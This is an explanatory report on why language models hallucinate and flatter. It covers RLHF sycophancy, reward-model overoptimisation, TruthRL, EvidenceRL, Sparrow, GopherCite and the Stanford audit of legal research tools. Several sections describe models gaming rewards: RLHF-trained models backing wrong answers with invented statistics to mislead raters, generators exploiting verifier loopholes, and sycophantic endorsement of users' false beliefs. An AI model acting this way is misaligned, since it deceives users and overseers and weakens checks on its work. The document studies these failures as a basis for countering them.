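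Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had already promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction and to let users personalise the model further.

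### How a thumbs-up can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking their blood-pressure tablets because they feel fine, and asks if that was sensible. An accurate answer explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms and tells the user to contact the prescriber, while a flattering answer praises them for listening to their body. The numbers below are invented. The thumbs score is the share of thumbs-up minus the share of thumbs-down, so 70% up and 30% down gives 0.4.

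| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs score | Total | How often the model gives it, main reward only | How often, with thumbs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 98% | 27% |
| Flattering | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2% | 73% |

The last two columns assume that the starting model gave each answer half the time and that β is 0.1. Most users like the accurate answer, and its main reward is still higher by the same margin as before. But its total reward is a tenth of a point lower than the flattering answer's, which is enough to make the model give the flattering answer most of the time.

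If developers multiply the thumbs score by a weight w, the accurate answer leads the flattering one by 0.4 − 0.5w, and the ranking reverses when w passes 0.8. Even at a weight of 0.5, where the accurate answer still ranks first, the flattering one has gone from 2% of responses to 18%. Changes that pass separate tests can also fail together. If two additions each favoured the flattering answer by 0.3 points, either one alone would leave the accurate answer ahead, but both together would put it behind.

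### Over-optimising a reward model

OpenAI's added signal had a bias that someone might have spotted in advance. A reward model can also fail without an added signal, because too much training against it exploits its small errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to most of those labels. They then trained a generator to score well on a smaller model and tracked its scores from both that model and the large one.

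At first both rose. Then the true score levelled off and fell, while the small model's score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. There the curve was d × (a − b × d), which peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They fitted this second curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for samples of up to 60,000.

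Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a developer can't use their curves to work out how many human judgements to buy.

For a given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the drift penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping at the right moment requires an independent measure of quality, because the reward being maximised doesn't show when the true score has peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods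 that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

When answers can be checked, checking a small share of them can correct a flawed reward. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) trained a model on arithmetic using a reward model with an exploitable flaw, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. When Wang verified 5% of the answers and used them to correct the reward, accuracy reached 98%, the same as when every answer was verified. Arithmetic is easy to check, but no program can verify advice about a quarrel or a treatment decision.

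### Wrong answers that persuade raters

Gao's experiment treats the large model's judgement as correct by definition. Human raters can make mistakes, and a model can learn through training to give answers that exploit those mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make the model deceptive.

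The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with about two simple tests of their own.

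Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people approved (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
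|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a different mix of questions. People also spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

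On reading questions, the trained model backed its wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations and stopped contradicting itself halfway through. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came more from the reward than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

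The models were small, and people with more time or expertise would catch more errors. Still, three minutes is longer than a user typically spends judging an answer before pressing a thumbs-up button. Developers have tried to give raters more information. For example, DeepMind showed them evidence from a web search beside Sparrow's answers, and OpenAI used RLHF to train a reviewer model, CriticGPT.

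### Do raters prefer flattery?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement and reward models learn this preference. Recent measurements support a weaker version of that explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three public collections of human comparisons by how far each endorsed the user's claims. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Raters often had good reason to prefer the more agreeable answer, because the user was right.

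The exceptions are worrying, though. When users made unjustified moral claims, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's leaned slightly towards correction. The preference for agreement also doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes questions in Chatbot Arena, but shrank in Anthropic's collection. The results evidently depend a good deal on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

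In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions even as it makes the model more honest on others, and an average over all questions would hide part of the increase in sycophancy.

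Replacing the raters with an AI judge can reintroduce the bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking schemes for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases when trained on schemes that emphasised these values, and in 36.9% when trained on schemes that emphasised the opposite. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to produce it.

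### Flattery since the update

Six months after the GPT-4o episode, flattery was still common across the industry. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 cases in which forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

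In a follow-up experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one adjusted not to flatter. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, so a company that trains on such ratings has an incentive to keep the flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence. The researchers gave 1,500 people choices about investments, donations, forecasts and similar matters, some with a chatbot and some without. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the side a person already favoured than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using it than people who decided alone. They apparently picked up useful information and discounted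 the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, users found it less useful and enjoyed it less.

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. Cheng's participants compared ordinary flattery with none, and Conlon and Schwardmann's compared it with an exaggerated kind, so users may like about as much flattery as they now get. The participants also faced different choices. Someone allocating a portfolio can use a fact that the chatbot supplies, but someone with a grievance mostly hears their own side of the story repeated. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and sycophancy did not trend upward in newer models.

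Training against flattery reduces it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy. In GPT-5's system card, a document on its safety testing, OpenAI reported that the sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

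Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the blood-pressure example, a penalty of 0.1 would make the two totals equal, and the model would again give each answer half the time. This is still well below the 98% accuracy it had before the thumbs score was added, because the correction only prevents training from adding to the starting model's sycophancy. They have not yet trained a model this way. That would require a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. A generator trained against an imperfect detector may learn the kinds of flattery the detector misses.

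Some flattery also arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, the newest from early 2026, questions containing doubtful claims, with or without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures don't show how often models wrongly agree with users in practice. But they suggest a risk in the greater personalisation that OpenAI promised as part of its response to the GPT-4o update. The researchers suggest that a system should summarise the user's profile differently, or leave it out, when a question calls for a factual correction.

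## Human feedback combined with search in Sparrow

A rater who does not know the answer to a question can still compare a proposed answer with a source. In 2022 DeepMind used this idea in Sparrow, a chatbot that combined human feedback with web search and a second model trained to recognise broken rules. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls Sparrow a research model and a proof of concept, and the company never released it. But it was an early system with several controls, and DeepMind measured how often errors still got through.

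### The parts of Sparrow

When a question called for facts, Sparrow searched Google and placed the results in the generator's input. The user then saw the supporting passage next to the answer.

DeepMind trained the first reward model by showing participants several answers to the same question and asking which they liked most. Only some answers came with evidence from the web, so the reward model also learned when an answer needed evidence. For example, an answer about the International Space Station needs evidence, but a reply to "Hi" does not.

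The second reward model scored Sparrow's responses for rule-breaking. DeepMind wrote a short list of rules, such as not making threats, not insulting people and not claiming to be human. It then paid people to talk to Sparrow and try to trick it into breaking them, and asked raters about each rule separately. Trying to provoke violations means far fewer conversations are needed to collect examples. If a chatbot broke a rule once in 2,000 ordinary conversations, raters would have to read about two million conversations to find a thousand violations. Asking about one rule at a time also gives clearer data than asking which answer is better, since a rater may reject an answer because it is insulting or merely because it is long.

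Sparrow drafted several answers to each message, some with search results and some without, and the two reward models together determined which one the user saw. DeepMind also used both models' scores in reinforcement learning. The rule model was therefore used first to train the generator and later to review its drafts.

Choosing the best of several drafts can improve answers more than reinforcement learning. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind forerunner of Sparrow that backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. On 115 factual questions, raters found the fine-tuned model's first answer plausible and supported 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61%. Letting a reward model pick the best of 64 drafts from the fine-tuned model, without reinforcement learning,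 raised it to 80%. Combining the two methods gave 75%, possibly because reinforcement learning had made the drafts more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. With so few questions, though, the difference between 75% and 80% could be chance.

### What got past Sparrow's controls

Participants judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence shown 78% of the time. When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time, compared with roughly three times as often for the original dialogue model.

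The 8% is more trustworthy than a score from the rule model, because training had raised that score directly. It does not estimate the violation rate in ordinary use, where few people try to provoke violations, and a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed more often. It also covers only the rules on DeepMind's list. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, an outside commentator, Zuccarelli, objected that hand-written rules may not cover rare and sensitive situations. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said the long-term goal was to handle many more rules, probably arranged in a hierarchy.

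The remaining 22% of factual answers failed a fairly lenient test. DeepMind acknowledged that Sparrow's answers still sometimes contained invented facts or were off topic. A hospital could not use a system that failed on one factual question in five, even if every supported answer were true.

### Why a supported answer can be false

DeepMind asked raters whether a passage supported an answer because even experts find it hard to verify that an answer is correct, whereas most people can compare a sentence with a passage. Raters should catch a claim that the passage does not contain, but this comparison does not show whether the passage itself is accurate.

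Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, to test whether GopherCite's supported answers were also true. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When people compared the same answers with the test's lists of right and wrong ones, they judged only 22.4% true. The original model, which gave no quotations, answered truthfully 31.0% of the time, although more of its answers were uninformative.

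When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered a question about what firemen do to houses containing controversial books by saying that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest they noticed the problem, but they marked both answers as supported.

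Better instructions would solve only part of this. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source has little to quote for the true answer. The requirement can therefore favour a false claim over a true one. The same problem would arise with a statement such as "no trial has tested these two drugs together", which may follow from a whole medical database without appearing in any sentence of it.

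A short quotation can also leave out important context. GopherCite's raters and reward model were given only the quoted text and the page title. In the anticoagulant example, a quotation of the rule for most adults would have passed both checks, even with the kidney exception in the next paragraph. GopherCite also wrote its answer before selecting the quotation, so the quotation did not show how the model arrived at the answer.

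The reward model was more useful for deciding when to abstain. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its best draft below a threshold. When it declined the lowest-scoring 30% of the factual questions, 90% of its remaining answers were supported and plausible, up from 80% when it answered every question. The system added the refusals after generation, so the generator had not learned to abstain.

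### TruthRL and the reward for abstaining

Training GopherCite's reward model required 33,242 human-rated pairs of answers. Later researchers replaced the raters with a verifier, an automatic check that supplies the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each answer with a known correct one. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1.

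For each question, the generator writes a group of answers. The training software then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two answers in a group of four are false and two are abstentions, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the false answers −1. Had the reward been −1 for everything except a correct answer, all four would have scored the same and the model would have learned nothing from them. If three answers are correct and one is an abstention, the average is 0.75 and training discourages the abstention.

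With these rewards, abstaining scores higher than the average answer only when false answers outnumber correct ones. This matches the 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a low threshold for medicine. To reach the 99% threshold in the earlier dose example, a developer would have to subtract 99 points for each false answer.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. The average results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 show how training and retrieval worked together.

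| Controls | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Retrieval only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| TruthRL only | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Retrieval gave Llama more correct answers but no fewer false ones, because the model also abstained less. TruthRL mostly turned false answers into abstentions. With both, Llama gave the most correct answers and the fewest false ones. Retrieval alone did reduce false answers in a second model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, from 61.4% to 46.5%, and adding TruthRL reduced them to 14.6%.

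On CRAG alone, with retrieval, TruthRL reduced Llama's false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rates exclude the questions a model gets right, so they are not comparable with these figures. Calculated that way, Llama's rate fell from 85% to 45%. On a subset of CRAG so hard that almost no training method produced correct answers, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, whereas models trained only for correctness answered nearly every question falsely.

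Fine-tuning on examples of abstention worked less well. In R-Tuning, developers find the questions that a model never answers correctly, label them "I don't know" and train the model on those labels. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original Llama model solved 83.0%, but after R-Tuning on CRAG it abstained on 91.3%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. On CRAG, false answers fell further, to 15.8%, but correct ones fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. They preferred giving zero for abstaining because their overall score subtracts false answers from correct ones, so one false answer cancels one correct answer. If a false answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the more cautious model is better.

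The verifier mattered as much as the points. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG's questions and gave almost no correct answers. This is probably because a crude check rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. If the reference is "4 July 1776" and the model writes "July 4th, 1776", a program that requires an exact match counts the answer as false. When most attempts lose a point, right or wrong, a model scores best by abstaining. The resulting 3.6% rate of false answers looks excellent if a developer reports it alone.

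### EvidenceRL and agreement with sources

TruthRL rewards a correct answer even if the model ignored the documents in its input. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, added a reward for agreement with the evidence. The generator writes out its reasoning with its answer. A separate, fixed model then reads the reasoning beside one piece of evidence at a time, such as a patient's physical examination or a retrieved passage, and estimates the probability that the evidence implies the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it:

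grounding score = P(implies) − P(contradicts)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The software keeps the score furthest from zero, whether it is positive or negative, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. The total reward is

reward = format + correctness + 2 × rescaled grounding

where format is 1 if a program can parse the output and correctness is at most 1. Reading the evidence in pieces prevents a long record from drowning out the one relevant finding. But keeping only the most extreme score has a cost. If an X-ray report supports a diagnosis with a score of 0.85 and a blood test contradicts it with −0.80, the reward is the same as if the blood test did not exist.

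The double weight on grounding also means a false answer can outscore a correct one. A false answer with a grounding score of 0.9 earns a total of 2.9 points, while a correct answer with a grounding score of −0.2 earns 2.8.

In the medical test, models read intensive-care records and listed possible heart diagnoses. Training raised the score of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, from 37.0 to 54.5, on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken diagnoses. A Llama with 70 billion weights scored lower without this training. The legal test used multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, each with a relevant legal passage. The table shows the 3-billion-weight model on the medical test and an 8-billion-weight Llama on the legal one. Tamo and colleagues give part of the table's breakdown, and the rest follows by subtraction.

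| Result (rounded) | Medical, before | Medical, after | Legal, before | Legal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with supported reasoning | 32% | 62% | 19% | 41% |
| Correct, with weak or contradicted reasoning | 12% | 9% | 39% | 20% |
| False, with supported reasoning | 34% | 24% | 7% | 22% |
| False, with weak or contradicted reasoning | 22% | 6% | 36% | 17% |

In the medical result, both accuracy and grounding improved, but every other model in the experiment gained less accuracy. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, correct diagnoses with supported reasoning rose only from 31% to 38%.

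In law, accuracy barely changed with training, rising from 57.3% to 60.7% with a margin of error of about nine points. However, the verifier judged the reasoning to be supported more often, for both correct and false answers. Among false legal answers, the share with supported reasoning rose from about one in six to more than half. A lawyer who checks only whether the cited passage fits the argument would therefore accept more false answers than before. Tamo and colleagues warn that well-cited reasoning can look authoritative when the conclusion is wrong, and their reward does not test whether the evidence is correct.

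The grounding reward also slightly lowered the model's score on the medical test. A version of the 3-billion-weight model trained without this reward scored 57.5, three points higher than the full version, but its average grounding score was 56 out of 100 instead of 77.

### Exploiting a verifier's mistakes

An automatic verifier can score millions of answers, which no group of raters could do. Scoring so many answers also gives a generator more chances to find ones that the verifier wrongly accepts. Srivastava and Aggarwal call this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well through a loophole without getting better at the task. One form of it is the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured under a reward model.

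A verifier can look reliable before training and still be easy to exploit. Suppose it is right about 98% of ordinary answers but accepts almost any false answer written in a certain style, such as one that repeats the source's wording before drawing a different conclusion. If the generator uses that style once in a thousand answers, a test on ordinary answers will hardly detect the weakness, but training will expose it. If β in the earlier drift-penalty formula is 0.1 and the style earns one point more reward than other answers, training to the exact maximum would raise the style's share from 0.1% of answers to about 96%. The penalty slows this growth, but it would slow a real improvement in the same way.

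Developers can check whether a model has learned to exploit the verifier it was trained with by grading its answers with a verifier not used in training. Wei and colleagues graded TruthRL's answers with three different language models and found false-answer rates between 18.2% and 20.2%, so the improvement did not depend on one judge's quirks. However, the three judges were similar in kind and might accept some of the same false answers.

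The evidence on EvidenceRL is more mixed. Its check on medical correctness compares the meaning of a diagnosis with that of the recorded one. Of the diagnoses it accepted, 97.2% were correct before training and 98.0% after. That is good evidence against exploitation of the check, although it also rejected many correct diagnoses that were worded differently. The evidence on the grounding check is weaker. According to the verifier used in training, the rate of wrong diagnoses that the evidence contradicted fell by 9.2 percentage points for the 3-billion-weight model. According to an independent verifier, no model's rate fell by more than 1.8 points. Tamo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the second verifier's lack of medical training, and point out that every measure still improved. That may fully explain the difference, but exploitation of the first verifier would produce the same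 pattern. Doctors could distinguish between these explanations by reading a sample of the reasoning.

Exploitation also limits how developers can combine these controls. If a hospital trains its generator against a verifier and then uses the same verifier to review the finished answers, training will already have removed many of the errors the verifier can detect. The remaining errors will include those the generator has learned to get past the verifier, so a high pass rate will be weak evidence that the answers are safe. DeepMind also used Sparrow's rule model for both training and review, so it needed people to try to break the finished system.

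## Retrieved sources in legal research tools

Sparrow and GopherCite searched the open web, so they could cite an advertising slogan or a summary of a novel as evidence. Lawyers have much better collections to search. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sell access to databases of statutes and court decisions in which editors mark the decisions that later courts have overruled. In 2023 each company connected a language model to its databases. The tools should rarely be wrong if poor sources were the main weakness of retrieval.

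### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model so that passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. "The tenant must leave" and "the renter has to vacate" share only the word "the", but their vectors should be close.

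When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the software compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the first number in q by the first in d, the second by the second and so on, then adds up the results. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The system ranks the passages by similarity and places the text of the best few in the generator's input, with the question and an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The generator then writes its answer.

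Suppose a lawyer asks how many days a tenant has to respond to an eviction claim. The collection contains a repealed statute that allowed ten days and the current one, which allows five and is worded differently. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the repealed statute is (0.6, 0.8) and the current statute is (0.28, 0.96). Each vector has a length of 1, so the repealed statute's similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the current statute's is 0.80. The repealed statute ranks first because the calculation doesn't account for whether a law is still in force. A tenant who relies on the ten-day limit could miss the deadline and lose their home.

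Legal companies therefore add their own steps. Wellen (2024), in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, lists five for the LexisNexis tool. The tool searches by words as well as meaning, favours recent documents, uses the company's records of how later courts treated each decision, favours authoritative courts, and finally confirms that each cited case is real. The last step should catch invented cases but not real cases that the answer misdescribes.

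For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case that another judge had decided. The researchers suspect that the search matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short decision.

### How errors multiply

If the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the generator uses it correctly in 90% of those cases, then 81% of answers pass both stages (0.9 × 0.9). Even a perfect search would raise this only to 90%. The model may still answer some of the remaining questions correctly from what it learned in training, but the citations in those answers are likely to be wrong.

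Many legal questions take more than one passage to answer, such as a rule, an exception to it and a later decision that narrowed the exception. If a search finds each of the three 90% of the time, and its misses are unrelated, it finds all three only 73% of the time. Surveys of the law in all 50 states are harder still. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that Westlaw and LexisNexis both market AI tools for such surveys, and that Westlaw advertises savings of "hours or even days". On the same assumption, a search that found the right law in each state 99% of the time would find all 50 in only about 61% of surveys.

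### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, carried out the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools. They registered their questions in March 2024, before running the evaluation, so they couldn't choose questions according to which ones the tools got wrong. There were 202 in all:

- 80 general research questions, including some from practice bar exams
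- 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law
- 22 based on a false premise
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

They put the questions to three tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles and guides by the company's own lawyers. They also tested GPT-4 without search. The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the results describe versions more than two years old.

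The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. It was accurate if it was correct and cited valid, applicable law for its key claims, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point or gave no citations for those claims. The study's definition of "grounded" is stricter than the usual one in computer science. An answer that faithfully repeats a retrieved case from the wrong state is grounded in the usual sense, but Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a cited authority must both exist and support the claim for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case.

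| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate mainly by failing to give a complete answer to most questions.

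All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. However, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention. An earlier study found that general models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. That study used different questions, so subtracting the new rates from those figures would not measure the benefit of retrieval.

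Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Magesh and colleagues point out that a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. By that rough estimate, length explains only about half the gap between the two products' hallucination rates.

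The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth evaluator, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade on 85% of them. With 202 questions, the rates have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard and do not present the rates as estimates for everyday use. They set out to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, and the results are strong evidence that it had not.

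### Where the errors came from

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare the documents with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. The table gives each cause's share of the hallucinated answers. The columns add up to more than 100% because a hallucination could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
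| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all questions on which each cause contributed to a hallucination. Failed searches contributed on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, sources that did not apply on about 6% and 8%, and reasoning errors on about 5% and 20%. The two tools' searches therefore failed about equally often. Westlaw's extra errors came mostly from how its generator used the documents it received, so a better search engine would not have fixed most of them.

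Avoiding some search failures required legal knowledge. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The question mentioned a motion to dismiss, so Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching.

The reasoning errors were often basic. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, including in a Supreme Court case. It also presented a defendant's announcement as the court's view, and wrote that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

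A safeguard in Westlaw's AI tool may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues never saw the tool cite a flagged case. But it sometimes repeated a rule from one without any citation. They suspect that the system writes the statement first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged cases. If so, users would get no citation for the claims most likely to be wrong.

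Flattery was a minor problem here, unlike in GPT-4o. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected false premises, and accuracy was highest on questions that contained them.

### When the model's memory conflicts with its sources

A model given a retrieved passage still uses what it learned in training. Each token's probability depends on both the weights and the input, and nothing in the procedure forces the model to prefer the passage. Magesh and colleagues suggest that conflict between the passage and the training is worst when a special rule departs from a general one. The general rule may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, and the exception only once, in the retrieved text.

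Abortion law provides a likely example. American courts applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion restrictions from 1992 until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. In 2024, Ask Practical Law AI presented the standard as current law and cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, including one with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Thirty years of legal writing in the training text may have outweighed the articles. The generator may also have received only excerpts that left out the reversal, but this cannot be checked because the tools did not show which parts of a document they used.

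In other cases the source is wrong. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules on whether certain deadlines limit a court's power to hear a case. The error seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision, which a 2004 Supreme Court ruling had probably made obsolete. A model that had information about the later ruling would have done better not to rely on the 1996 decision.

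Training a model to follow its evidence, as Tamo and colleagues did, should help in the abortion example but could make the bankruptcy error more likely. To choose correctly, the model needs information about which court decided a case, when, and how later courts treated it. Legal databases record much of this, but it helps only if the system passes it to the generator and the generator uses it.

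### The vendors' claims and objections

LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI to all its US customers in October 2023 and promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* later called them "100% hallucination-free" but added that the company did not promise perfection. The claim was that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive went further, saying that retrieval in Westlaw's tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

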